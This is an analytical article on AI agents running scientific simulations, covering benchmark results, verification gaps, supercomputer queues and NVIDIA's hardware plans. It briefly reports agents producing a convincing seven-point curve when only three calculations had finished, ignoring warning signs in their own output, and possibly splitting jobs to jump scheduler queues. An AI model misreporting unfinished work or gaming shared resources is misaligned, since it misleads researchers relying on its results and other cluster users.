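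Agents are more likely to misuse software when they get no error message. In three models' failed runs, all 18 software-misuse errors came from tasks in which the agent wrote input files without running them. Error messages don't help with wrong physics, though. One workflow calculates how strongly the magnetic moments of neighbouring atoms interact in chromium nitride. As part of it, a program fits localised functions to the electrons and prints how widely each one spreads. In successful runs the spread was 25 to 28 square ångströms. In nine of the 15 failed runs, it reached 105 to 215 or the fit didn't converge, and the interaction strengths were wrong by as much as 116%. Each time, the agent carried on despite the warning sign in its own output. GPT-6.1 Sol didn't fail this way, and with full instructions it got the chromium nitride workflow right in all three runs.

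*DFT-Agent Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on more than 200 Quantum Espresso tasks, scored from 0 to 1. Agents scored about 0.9 or higher on easy tasks such as finding a crystal's stable shape. The hardest task was to calculate a crystal's stiffness in every direction by deforming it slightly and measuring the stress. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 0.18 on it because its fitting code gave values of the right size but the wrong sign. Purpose-built tools raised its score to 0.40. Opus 4.8 didn't make this mistake and scored 0.62 without the tools and 0.59 with them.

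Liu and colleagues also checked whether the required calculations had run. They rejected 26 runs (1.6%), 20 of which had scored at least 0.85. Some faults were clerical, such as naming the wrong log file. Others were more serious, since an agent can produce a convincing seven-point curve when only three of the seven calculations have finished. The reference answers weren't always right either. For cobalt oxide, the testers had used an approximation that distorts the crystal, so the agent scored zero when it correctly refused to submit the distorted structure.

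Reproducing a published claim from start to finish is harder for agents than completing one step. The best system in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (May 2026) succeeded only about half the time. Agents struggled even when given the original output and asked only to judge whether it supported the claim.

### Molecular dynamics

A molecular dynamics program repeatedly calculates the force on every atom and moves the atoms forward in time by about a femtosecond. *MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 169 of these simulations in two programs, LAMMPS and GROMACS. To solve a task, an agent had to get every requested quantity within 5% of a reference value. The two strongest agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.2.

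| Stage reached | Claude Code, easy tasks | Codex, easy tasks | Claude Code, hard tasks | Codex, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to run the simulation | 84% | 98% | 68% | 60% |
| Gave an answer | 33% | 37% | 25% | 24% |
| Got everything right | 21% | 21% | 4% | 4% |

Most attempts failed before they produced an answer. When the agents did answer, they were right about three times in five on easy tasks and one time in six on hard ones.

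The time limit probably lowered these scores. Agents had five minutes plus three times the reference simulation's running time, so for a two-minute simulation they had 11 minutes to plan, debug and run it. The models are also several generations old, since Kumar and colleagues ran the tests in April and May 2026. Newer models would almost certainly do better. GPT-6.2 Astra failed only two of the 94 tasks that Zhang and colleagues set, so it must have passed at least eight of the ten that involve LAMMPS. However, those tasks came with more guidance.

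Purpose-built tools made a large difference to earlier models. *MDCrow* (2025) describes an agent with more than 40 tools that completed 72% of its developers' molecular dynamics tasks using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A language model with only a Python interpreter and the right packages completed 28%. *ChatAtom* reports a similar improvement across six models and eight LAMMPS tasks. With its system, more scripts ran to completion and more results were physically correct than when the same models wrote scripts unaided.

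A simulation script can pass a syntax check and still get the physics wrong. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) describes an agent that used LAMMPS's own syntax check, so all its scripts had valid syntax. But in a thermal conductivity task, it left out the "virial" option. Without that option, LAMMPS includes a contribution from the atoms' motion that doesn't belong in that part of the heat flow, and still returns a number. A second agent caught the mistake by comparing the script with the manual.

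### Fluid dynamics

The gap between finishing a simulation and getting the right answer is widest in fluid dynamics. In *EasyFoam*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 difficult tasks for OpenFOAM, an open-source program for simulating fluid flow. The tasks include simulating the air around a car, a rising bubble and a supersonic nozzle. The researchers compared their own agent, EasyFoam, with three earlier ones, running all four on the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

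| Agent | Finished | Numerically sound | Right values for the requested quantities | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyFoam | 72 | 62 | 7 | 6 |
| Foam-Agent | 27 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatCFD | 13 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

EasyFoam produced 56 simulations that were numerically sound but failed the final check. In 51 of them, it extracted the requested quantities, but at least one quantity, such as a bubble's shape or a flow rate, was too far from the reference. On 126 easier tasks, it finished 98% and got 41% fully right.

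In *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in 30 tasks about wind around buildings. Each task carried 60 points for complete, traceable files and 40 for the numbers, which a separate program recalculated from the raw output. A basic agent earned at least 60 points on 28 tasks but received credit for its numbers on only six. With automatic checks and a review by a second model call, the agent received credit for its numbers on 17 tasks and used about 13% fewer tokens, averaging 5.5 million per task.

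These fluid dynamics results probably understate what the best models can do, because both teams used cheap DeepSeek models. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) tested stronger models on 146 tasks in specialist software, including OpenFOAM, which the agents operated through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest average score, 73.7%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 57.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 57.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 22.6%, but cost an average of $0.23 per task, compared with $6.50 for Fable 5.1. These averages cover many programs and fields, so they don't show how much a better model would improve the fluid dynamics results.

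### A silent error: the wrong heat flux at the ground

One of the urban wind tasks shows how a simulation can finish normally and still be wrong. The agent had to compare how much air moves up and down above a city in three cases, one without heating and two with different amounts. Warm ground heats the air above it, which then rises and mixes with the air higher up. The simulation needs a setting, called the heat-flux boundary condition, that specifies how much heat enters through the ground.

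The agent set a heat flux that didn't match the task. OpenFOAM could not detect the error, because any reasonable value could be correct for some city on some day. The software solved the equations for the wrong conditions and produced believable figures for vertical air movement.

After 92 steps, the agent declared the task complete. Fixed checks then confirmed that the files were readable, the data had the right dimensions and the reported numbers matched the raw output, but they didn't catch the error. In the next stage, a language model compared the simulation's records with the written requirements and found that the heat flux was inconsistent with them. The agent corrected the boundary and reran all three cases. A second review found that the agent's analysis script couldn't reproduce the reported figures, so the agent fixed that too and submitted at step 130.

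The agent's final score was 85 out of 100. It earned full marks for its files and for results that the scoring program could recalculate, but none of the 15 points for agreement with an independent reference simulation. Although the review had caught a real error, the corrected answer was still inaccurate.

### Analysis of experimental data

Agents also analyse measurements, and their scores vary widely by field. In *OSWorld-Science*, Fable 5.1 scored 89% on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, GPT-6 Astra 54% and Opus 5 33%, while no other model scored above 15%. In medical imaging, GPT-6 Astra led with about 69%. More computation helped in some cases. On 23 tasks with images of tissue samples, Opus 5 rose from 44% at its medium reasoning setting to 60% at its highest. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 did not exceed 22% at any setting.

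Real measurements rarely come with a known answer, so the agent also has to decide which explanations to consider. *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that plans this kind of analysis for experiments on crystal defects that behave as small quantum systems. The researchers gave it the same document 30 times, and the resulting plans overlapped substantially but weren't identical. Plans from Claude Fable, the stronger model, usually listed more candidate explanations and fallback methods than plans from Claude Sonnet, but rarely included an effect that appeared in none of Sonnet's plans.

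### Whether the same request gives the same simulation

A request in ordinary language, such as "Simulate the wind around this building", leaves open many choices, including the turbulence model, the grid and how long to run before taking averages. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (2026), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, points out that different choices can all be physically valid and still describe different simulations. Its agent logs its assumptions but not the choices it leaves to the software's defaults. Someone who repeats the work from the log with another program, or a later version with different defaults, could get a different result without knowing why.

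Stronger models are more consistent. When Zhang and colleagues ran 20 tasks five times each, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 17 of them every time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed only seven every time and passed 11 others only some of the time. Rerunning a failed task may help a laboratory if the model fails at random, but not if it makes the same mistake each time. All four agents in one comparison made the same error in a LAMMPS input file, and three of the models repeated it in all 15 further attempts.

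Results from a single benchmark run can also be unreliable. Liu and colleagues found that scores for repeated attempts at the same electronic-structure task varied by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than the typical difference between the two agents they compared. They recommend at least three repeats before drawing conclusions about individual tasks.

Reproducibility can be good under controlled conditions. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) reports that researchers at three American universities reran 12 problems on their own hardware, using only the written instructions. All 12 gave acceptable solutions, with differences of about 3% for problems based on differential equations and 5% for problems with a random element. But the developers had used these problems while building the system, so results on new ones might vary more.

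### Large campaigns and laboratory confirmation

Agents can keep a large supercomputer busy. *Multi-Agent Orchestration for High-Throughput Materials Screening on a Leadership-Class System* (2026) describes a materials-screening campaign on Argonne's Aurora. A single agent making one tool call at a time would leave much of Aurora unused, so the developers built a hierarchy in which many agents submit work through a shared MCP server. The system completed a high proportion of its tasks and added little overhead.

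Completed tasks are evidence only for the first level of success. Livermore's fluid-mixing campaign went further by finding a better design, but the design's score came from the same simulation code the agents used to search for it.

None of these tests or campaigns includes a candidate that an agent chose by simulation and a laboratory then confirmed. Los Alamos's results for its actinium molecules come only from calculations. Its alloy project tests real samples but appears not to use physics simulation. The evidence is therefore thinnest at the third level, which NVIDIA relies on when it promises faster discovery.

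### How far better models and automatic checks can go

Agents will probably make fewer errors in future. GPT-5.6 Sol had nine failures on the 94 materials tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol had three and GPT-6.2 Astra had two. Automatic checks also help weaker models. *LatticeMind* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini, working alone, wrote VASP inputs that ran in seven of 19 cases. In particular, it failed to pass the electron density from one stage of a calculation to the next. With a system that validated each stage, the same model passed the reference checks in all 19 cases.

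Agents can learn from past failures without any change to the model. Yin and colleagues had an agent study failed simulations and rewrite EasyFoam's written procedures. On 57 new tasks, the number of fully correct results rose from 18 to 27. Under one new procedure, the agent first does a short trial run to make sure the simulation will save the needed data. Checks can be quick; in the urban wind tests, the fixed checks took an average of 21 seconds per task.

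Knowing what to check is harder. *CFD Forge* (Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani, 2026) gives the example of a simulation of turbulent flow around a cube. The solver finished and the average drag settled, which would normally suggest that the simulation had run long enough. But the swings in the sideways force were still growing, so the flow hadn't finished developing. A check on that growth gave a ratio of 2.10, above the limit of 1.25, but the researchers wrote the check only after they had the data. An automated campaign that checked only drag would have accepted the run.

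The same researchers planted faults in the records of a good simulation and had a small Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, judge the results. It accepted 12 of the 13 faulty records in which the fault was visible, including one with a note that the solver hadn't completed. When given the results of fixed numerical checks, it accepted none. A simple rule based on the checks did equally well without a language model. A stronger model might judge better, but someone would still have to write suitable checks for each new kind of flow. Those checks can also have bugs. One that Oza and colleagues wrote treated a routine start-up message as a fatal error and rejected a healthy run.

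An agent's checks on its own work are weak if they all depend on the same assumption. In one *OSWorld-Science* task, Opus 5 had to reconstruct a molecule from a drawing. It got the atoms and bonds right but part of the three-dimensional arrangement wrong. It then checked the structure by converting it into other formats, and each conversion reproduced the error. *GURU* (2026) cites an aerospace roadmap, updated this year, which concludes that agents in fluid dynamics are not yet mature enough to replace the solver or the analyst.

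Errors in writing inputs and using software will probably keep falling quickly, since each new model makes fewer of them and the programs report many of the rest. Errors of scientific judgement are harder to remove because a new material or design, unlike a benchmark problem, has no reference answer. Researchers can still test a new result by repeating the simulation on a finer grid, using a second method, or making the material or design in a laboratory.

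The first two of these tests use more computing time. Halving both the grid spacing and the time step of a three-dimensional simulation takes about 16 times as much computation. If a campaign simulates 1,000 designs and repeats the best ten this way, the repeats use as much computing time as 160 ordinary runs. Careful verification would add to the demand for simulation that NVIDIA predicts, even if agents improve and propose fewer poor candidates.

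## How much faster simulation would shorten research

Suppose an agent sets up every simulation correctly and a new chip runs each one three times as fast, the gain NVIDIA claims over Blackwell. Discoveries would come three times as fast only if simulation took up all the time between having an idea and knowing whether it works. One round of research usually includes several other stages:

cycle time = reasoning + setup + queue + simulation + analysis + experiment

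A faster chip shortens the simulation stage. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that dates from 1967, gives the effect on the whole cycle:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the fraction of the cycle spent on simulation, s is the speed-up of the simulation and S is the speed-up of the cycle. Even if simulation became instant, S couldn't exceed 1/(1 − f). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the law to AI-assisted chip design. If writing candidate designs takes a fifth of the time, a tool that writes them 20 times as fast makes the whole process only 1.235 times as fast.

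### A ten-hour cycle

For example, an agent might spend an hour on reasoning and setup, two hours in the queue, six hours on simulation and an hour on analysis.

| Stage | Today | Simulation three times faster | Instant simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and setup | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Queue | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Simulation | 6 hours | 2 hours | 0 hours |
| Analysis | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
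| Total | 10 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Gain | | 1.67 times | 2.5 times |

Assuming a two-hour queue may understate the chip's benefit. If the jobs ahead in the queue also run three times as fast, the wait could fall to 40 minutes and the cycle to four hours and 40 minutes, a gain of 2.1 times. But the queue will stay short only if users don't submit more work, and NVIDIA expects them to submit a lot more.

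If the research cycle also includes a week-long (168-hour) laboratory test, faster simulation shortens the cycle by only about 2%, from 178 hours to 174.

Real projects also do several things at once. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that finishing one stage early may save no time if the next stage isn't ready. If a laboratory can test one material a week and the computer always has the next candidate waiting, faster simulation won't increase the number of tests.

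### Where the time goes in real campaigns

Few groups publish a breakdown of their time, and the published figures vary widely. The figures most favourable to NVIDIA come from *By how much can closed-loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?* (Kavalsky, Hegde and colleagues, 2022), a catalyst study by Carnegie Mellon University, MIT and Citrine Informatics, a materials-software company. The team timed a researcher who calculated how strongly a molecular fragment sticks to a copper surface containing a nickel atom. Preparing the calculations and handling the data took 49 minutes by hand, and the two simulations took 21 and 46 hours. The team estimated that another nine hours were lost because jobs ended or crashed when nobody was watching.

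Automation cut the 49 minutes to about 15 seconds and removed the nine-hour delay. Almost all the remaining time was simulation, so a chip three times as fast would have made the work nearly three times as fast. NVIDIA's argument therefore gets stronger as agents improve at the other stages. Shin and colleagues expect large gains at those stages, because research often stalls while people analyse data, plan the next experiment or arrange access to equipment.

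But in the same study, a better starting position for the molecular fragment and a better magnetic setting made the simulation 2.3 times faster without new hardware, cutting the run from 46 hours to 20.

In other campaigns, the language model takes up much of the time. *QuantumMatterExplorer* (Nys, Jreissaty and Carrasquilla, 2026) describes an agent that explores how the magnetic order in a chain of atoms changes with the forces between them. In one of the paper's time breakdowns, the language model took 61% of the time and simulation took 38%. In another, the language model took 29% and simulation took 70%.

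One eight-hour study included 453 model calls and 222 simulations with the team's main method. The agent found most of the expected types of order but missed one that repeats every three atoms. It had measured a wavelength close to three atoms but didn't recognise its importance, so it never ran the test that could have confirmed the pattern. Nys and colleagues believe a larger time budget would improve results, but here the agent also needed to work out what to test.

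Three more campaigns show how far the balance can shift:

- *Athanor* (2026) describes agents that ran AI-training experiments for 104 hours. They spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs to run and 3.6% reasoning. The jobs weren't physical simulations, but they show what happens when each run is long.
- In *MatHarness* (2026), an agent ran about five days of quantum calculations during a materials project that lasted several weeks. People intervened 16 times.
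- Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, report a session of about 80 minutes in which the calculations took less than five.

Amdahl's law turns these breakdowns into estimates of what a threefold speed-up would have achieved.

| Campaign | Share of time spent on calculation | Gain from calculation three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Kavalsky and colleagues, automated | Nearly 100% | Nearly 3 times |
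| Kavalsky and colleagues, by hand | 87% | 2.4 times |
| *Athanor* | 87% | 2.4 times |
| Nys and colleagues, more simulation | 70% | 1.9 times |
| Nys and colleagues, more reasoning | 38% | 1.3 times |
| *MatHarness*, if it lasted two weeks | 36% | 1.3 times |
| Möller and colleagues, 80-minute session | Under 7% | Under 1.05 times |

The estimates assume that the new chip speeds up every calculation equally, and the catalyst figures leave out time spent waiting in the queue. They also cover only the campaign itself. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) reports a survey of 31 PhD students in computer systems, who spent 20.1% of their research time evaluating ideas. If all of that were simulation, a threefold speed-up would make their research about 15% faster. The share is probably higher in computational chemistry, but those researchers also have to choose problems and write papers.

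A research project can run out of money before it runs out of time. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) reports on 16 agents that each had at least a week to search for materials. Twelve stopped because they reached their spending limit and four finished their reports early, so none reached the deadline. A faster chip would have helped the twelve only if it also made their work cheaper.

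### Why batch queues suit agents badly

A supercomputer's batch queue works well for a simulation that runs unattended for ten hours, but much less well for an agent that tries something for three minutes, reads the error message and tries again.

Suppose an agent needs five three-minute trials before its main run, and each trial waits two hours in the queue. The trials take 10 hours and 15 minutes, of which only 15 minutes is computing. A chip three times as fast would save 10 minutes.

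AI agents already run jobs in shorter cycles than people do. In *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) studied almost four weeks of logs from a Harvard cluster with about 2,000 GPUs. About a third of the agents' jobs finished within a minute, compared with 9% of people's jobs. Agents cancelled 10.3% of their jobs, often after checking the early output, while people cancelled 2.3%. Agents typically took 16 minutes to submit a job, inspect or edit something and submit again, while people took 30.

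The median agent job on the Harvard cluster ran for 193 seconds. If a job of that length were part of a 16-minute loop, running it three times as fast would shorten the loop by about 13%. The agents and people in the study did different work, so the comparison doesn't show that agents caused all the differences between their jobs. Still, many of the agents' jobs were so short that time spent in the queue could easily matter more than the speed of the chip.

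Faster chips can indirectly shorten the wait in the queue, because schedulers fit short jobs into gaps before larger reservations, a method called backfilling. If 40 machines are free from 4 p.m. until a large job starts at 7 p.m., a two-hour simulation can use them but a six-hour one can't. The job's owner has to request a realistic time limit, because the scheduler uses that limit to check whether the job fits.

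An agent can also look for a system with a shorter wait. *Diamond Agent* (2026) compares four shared systems and finds that queue length alone is a poor guide to availability. One had a median of 823 waiting jobs but 35 free GPUs, probably because many of the jobs needed more resources than were available together. A development partition, a group of machines set aside for testing, had one waiting job and 11 free GPUs. For a short trial, choosing the right system could save far more time than using a faster processor.

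#### What computing centres have tried

In *SC'26 recap*, Lockwood (2026) reports that agents arrived on supercomputers before most centres were ready, because users began running tools such as Claude Code on their own. Lockwood, who works for the storage company VAST Data, found that some of the most sophisticated centres were the least prepared.

Several centres direct agents to machines that can respond quickly. The Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster* tells Harvard users to run the agent itself in a small job on a test partition. For short GPU checks, the institute offers slices of a GPU in an interactive partition, where users can enter commands and see results as they work. NCAR, the US atmospheric research centre, provides a command that submits one heavy step as a batch job and waits for the result. The agent can use it much like an ordinary command, but the job still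 has to queue and its computing time comes out of the user's allocation.

Other measures limit how much computing time an agent can use. Purdue University requires an explicit time limit on every substantial job, so that a forgotten one can't run indefinitely. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, from the non-profit AI institute Ai2, describes a system that combines time budgets, fair shares for different users and time-slicing, in which jobs take turns on the same GPUs. Ai2 built it mainly for large training jobs, but similar budgets could also stop one group's agents from filling a simulation queue.

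Software can reduce how often an agent has to queue. *RASER* (2026) uses job arrays, groups of related jobs that a user submits together, and lets idle jobs in the array take tasks from a shared list. Once the array is running, new tasks don't need their own places in the scheduler's queue. The method works on existing clusters without changes to their software.

If short jobs get priority, an agent could split a long simulation into five-minute pieces and save its progress after each. Zheng and colleagues warn that this would let it jump the queue and overload the scheduler. Virginia Tech's *Acceptable Use Policy* already discourages large numbers of very short jobs in favour of fewer, longer ones. A centre could cap how many priority jobs each user runs at once, but it would still have to distinguish genuine tests from pieces of a longer run.

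Some centres don't allow the kind of campaign NVIDIA describes. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* bans autonomous AI workflows on its shared systems. NERSC, the Berkeley centre that will run Doudna, allows coding agents under a user's direction but doesn't want them to work unsupervised. If a person has to approve each round, an agent that finishes one at midnight may have to wait until morning, however fast the chip is.

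### Laboratory tests as a bottleneck

Some laboratories are so fast that testing a mixture may be quicker than simulating it. Möller and colleagues connected their agent to a robot that can measure about one droplet a minute to find out how far a liquid spreads on a surface. In another campaign, a chemistry robot returned results roughly once an hour, and the yield of a reaction rose from 30% to 59% over five days and 23 valid experiments. The agent chose the conditions with an optimiser that learned from the measurements, so a faster simulation chip would have made no difference.

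Agents can also save time on the decisions between experiments. Möller and colleagues cite a catalyst campaign in which people spent 34.7 hours reasoning about 160 experiments, while an agent spent about one hour and ran experiments at twice the rate. But the human team found a catalyst that was more active, on average, than those from two agent runs. The agent had concentrated on a narrow group of recipes and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught.

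When each test takes weeks, simulation is most useful for choosing what to test. Suppose a test takes a week and 10% of candidates succeed. A team that tests them one at a time can expect to need ten weeks to find one that works. If more thorough simulation raised the success rate to 15%, the expected time would fall to under seven weeks. That would save more than three weeks, while running the same simulation faster saves four hours per cycle. The 2% figure understates how much a fast chip could help a team that uses the extra speed to choose better candidates. The gain depends on how well the simulation predicts laboratory results, which NVIDIA's launch figures don't measure.

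### Screening more candidates in the same time

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. Supercomputer users often have a fixed amount of machine time instead and use any extra speed to do more work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents and cites Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl. If a campaign has 30,000 GPU-hours and each candidate needs three, it can screen 10,000 candidates, or 30,000 with a chip three times as fast. This is the best case for NVIDIA because the full threefold gain turns into extra simulations, however long the other stages take.

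However, testing three times as many candidates won't make the best one three times as good. If the candidates are random and their quality follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, statisticians can calculate how far above average the best one is likely to be.

| Candidates screened | Expected best, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 30,000 | 4.1 |
| 90,000 | 4.4 |

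Each tripling of the number of candidates adds only about a quarter of a standard deviation. For a battery maker that wants the highest possible capacity, this may be a small improvement for a lot of computing.

The gain looks better when a team needs a candidate that passes a fixed threshold. If a useful material has to be at least four standard deviations above average, a search of 10,000 candidates has a 27% chance of including one, and a search of 30,000 has a 61% chance.

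Simulation errors reduce the gain, because an error may have inflated the top-ranked candidate's score. If simulated and real quality have a correlation of 0.7, the real quality of the top-ranked candidate is about 2.7 standard deviations above average in a search of 10,000 candidates, and about 2.9 in a search of 30,000. Raising the correlation to 0.75 would improve the search of 10,000 by about as much as tripling the number of candidates. A team with a faster chip may therefore benefit more from making its simulations more accurate than from running more of them.

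#### When guided search does better

A guided search, such as one run by an optimiser, works well when similar candidates have similar properties, because each result then provides information about many others. Suppose the search finds a family of materials whose average is two standard deviations above that of the whole set, and whose standard deviation is 80% as large. The best of just 1,000 candidates from that family should be about 4.6 standard deviations above the original average, better than the best of 90,000 random ones. If small changes to a material have unpredictable effects, each result provides little information about other candidates, and a guided search loses its advantage over a random one.

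Kavalsky and colleagues tested a guided search on about 300 metal catalysts whose properties were already known. It found all 33 with the desired property within 100 steps, about three times as fast as random selection. They acknowledge that random selection is an imperfect baseline, since chemists use what they already know. An agent's gain over an experienced chemist would probably be smaller.

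Guided search reduces the number of simulations but makes the speed of each one more important. A random search can run hundreds of simulations at once, while a strictly guided search has to wait for each result. At 20 hours each, 100 successive simulations take 83 days. A chip three times as fast would cut that to 28. Buck describes a similar situation, in which agents use each simulation to choose the next step. Many teams would compromise by running simulations in batches, which requires more simulations but finishes sooner.

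It is harder to establish whether extra computing leads to more discoveries in practice. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) finds that research using both AI and supercomputers is much more likely to be highly novel and influential. But access to them is concentrated in rich countries and elite institutions, which might produce more novel and influential research anyway.

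### Whether surrogates reduce the demand for simulation

The Harvard logs give some support to NVIDIA's forecast that agents will increase the demand for simulation. Users who ran coding agents made up 19.5% of the people in the study but used 29.1% of the CPU time and 42.7% of the GPU time. However, people who already used the most computing may have been the first to adopt agents, and the GPU time included AI work as well as simulation.

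Surrogate models could let agents work without running a full simulation for every candidate. For the catalyst data, Kavalsky and colleagues estimate that a surrogate could reach the accuracy they wanted after training on about a quarter of the candidates, so the other three-quarters would need no full simulation. The agent in *MatHarness* ran 171 simulations with a surrogate and 50 production runs with the full quantum method.

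Surrogates need full simulations for training and checking, but they can still reduce the total. Suppose a team would otherwise simulate all of its 10,000 candidates. If it trains a surrogate on 2,500 of them and uses full simulations to check the best 1% of the pool (100 candidates), it needs 2,600 simulations, or 74% fewer.

Cheap screening may also encourage the team to search much more widely. If the same surrogate remains accurate for a larger pool, the number of full simulations is:

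full simulations = 2,500 + 0.01 × candidates screened

The total returns to 10,000 when the team screens 750,000 candidates. Above that number, the surrogate increases the demand for simulation. NVIDIA's forecast therefore depends on agents proposing vastly more candidates, or on surrogates needing frequent retraining because the new candidates differ from the old ones. *Online Surrogate Repair* (2026) describes a method meant to reduce the second source of demand by correcting the surrogate during a search, so that the number of compute-heavy simulations needn't grow as the search gets longer.

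Agents may also find ways to speed up each full simulation. Like NVIDIA, *LLM-Guided Test-Time Discovery of Quantum-Chemical Approximation Algorithms* (2026) identifies simulation as a major remaining bottleneck in the search for materials. It presents an agent that writes and tests faster approximations inside existing chemistry programs, which could reduce computing time on the hardware a laboratory already has.

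Full simulation is unlikely to disappear. An AMD executive said at SC26 that researchers recognise AI will never replace HPC, according to *Researchers ‘recognize that AI will never replace HPC,’ says AMD executive* (Roach, 2026). AMD has an interest in saying so, but the need to check surrogates on unfamiliar materials supports the prediction. For a laboratory planning a purchase, it is more useful to estimate how many of those checks it will run each year. A group that moves to a new class of materials every few months will keep needing large blocks of simulation for training, while a group that searches the same class for years could do most of its screening with one surrogate on the GPUs it already owns.

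## Why NVIDIA is selling AI for science

NVIDIA was promoting agents to supercomputing centres months before it announced Rubin HPC. On 22 June 2026, at the ISC High Performance conference in Hamburg, NVIDIA presented Vera Rubin as a platform for science and for "the era of agents". Dion Harris, an NVIDIA executive, called Los Alamos's upcoming machines the first agentic AI supercomputers, though the company's own descriptions of them are more restrained.

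### The laboratories buying Vera Rubin

The June announcement named five supercomputers, three of them at Los Alamos.

| Supercomputer | Location | Builder | Purpose | Role of agents in NVIDIA's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Los Alamos | HPE | National security | None |
| Vision | Los Alamos | HPE | Open research in materials, nuclear energy, fusion and quantum computing | One of several uses |
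| Veritas | Los Alamos | HPE | Scientific discovery | "Designed for agents" |
| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley | Dell | Large simulations, AI, and data from scientific instruments | None |
| Blue Lion | Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, near Munich | HPE | Astrophysics, environmental and life sciences | None |

Only Veritas, which combines Rubin GPUs with separate groups of Vera CPUs, fits Harris's description well. An agent's scripts and tool calls run mostly on CPUs, so separate CPUs could let an agent prepare its next batch without occupying expensive GPUs. But Los Alamos is buying the same family of processors for Mission, which runs national security work. A supercomputer's suitability for agents may depend more on how the laboratory manages it than on its processors. The separate CPUs won't help much if an agent on Veritas has to wait two hours to test a three-minute job.

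NVIDIA gave an opening date for only one of the five machines, Blue Lion, which should come online in 2027. It gave no processor counts for any of them, only a maximum of 144 GPUs per rack. It said Blue Lion will have about 30 times the computing power of the Leibniz centre's current system, but didn't specify the kind of arithmetic. This matters because NVIDIA rates a full Vera Rubin rack at 7 exaflops for AI and 5 petaflops in native FP64, a ratio of 1,400 to one. A climate modeller and someone training a language model could therefore see very different gains from the same machine.

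All five machines use the current Rubin generation. Manufacturers expected to start selling the four-GPU boards for such systems in the last quarter of 2026, about two years before Rubin HPC. The laboratories chose Vera Rubin, which lacks the feature NVIDIA now presents as the key to faster discovery. Since centres usually run a large machine for several years, these laboratories may be among the last to want a replacement in 2028.

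### A rack of CPUs for codes that don't run on GPUs

Many research groups have never rewritten their programs for GPUs. A climate model can contain hundreds of thousands of lines of code written by dozens of scientists, and moving it to GPUs can take years. At SC26, NVIDIA announced a liquid-cooled rack of 192 Vera CPUs for these groups. NVIDIA says it suits climate modelling, molecular dynamics and other "unaccelerated" work, which runs on CPUs alone.

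Each Vera CPU has 88 cores and up to 1.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so a full rack of 192 CPUs has 16,896 cores and about 230 terabytes per second. A rack of 144 Rubin GPUs has nearly 14 times that bandwidth, so a memory-bound code that a group has already moved to GPUs could run far faster there. The CPU rack's advantage is its memory capacity of about 300 terabytes, roughly seven times what the 144 GPUs have in their own high-bandwidth memory.

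The German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ) in Hamburg has chosen Vera CPUs for its next supercomputer, HLRE-5. This choice helps test NVIDIA's case for Rubin HPC, because the company regularly cites climate modelling as work that needs the new chip. It suggests that, for some of DKRZ's programs, the main obstacle to using GPUs is the effort of rewriting code. A faster GPU in 2028 wouldn't remove that obstacle, though coding agents might.

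The rack also cost NVIDIA relatively little to develop because it reuses the chassis, power and cooling parts of the company's main AI rack, the NVL72. Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro will sell it.

With this rack, NVIDIA can sell hardware for nearly every step of a simulation campaign, including steps that rely on older codes its GPUs can't run. A laboratory can mix in other companies' products, but NVIDIA makes money from several parts of the system even if the laboratory never buys Rubin HPC.

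### The $1 billion commitment and the Genesis Mission

On 8 October, five weeks before SC26, NVIDIA announced commitments to American science that it values at $1 billion over five years. They are part of its work on the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to speed up research with AI. President Trump created the programme by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reports that several federal agencies are contributing.

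The form of NVIDIA's commitment is still vague. *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the commitment will support university research, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve the government, but NVIDIA hasn't disclosed how much each will get. *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* (Lilly, 2026) also notes that there is no itemised breakdown.

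The White House's account suggests that much of the support pledged to the Genesis Mission won't be cash. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits, which let researchers use a company's computers without paying. NVIDIA pledged the most, $1 billion, or about 42% of the total. AMD pledged $500 million and OpenAI $200 million.

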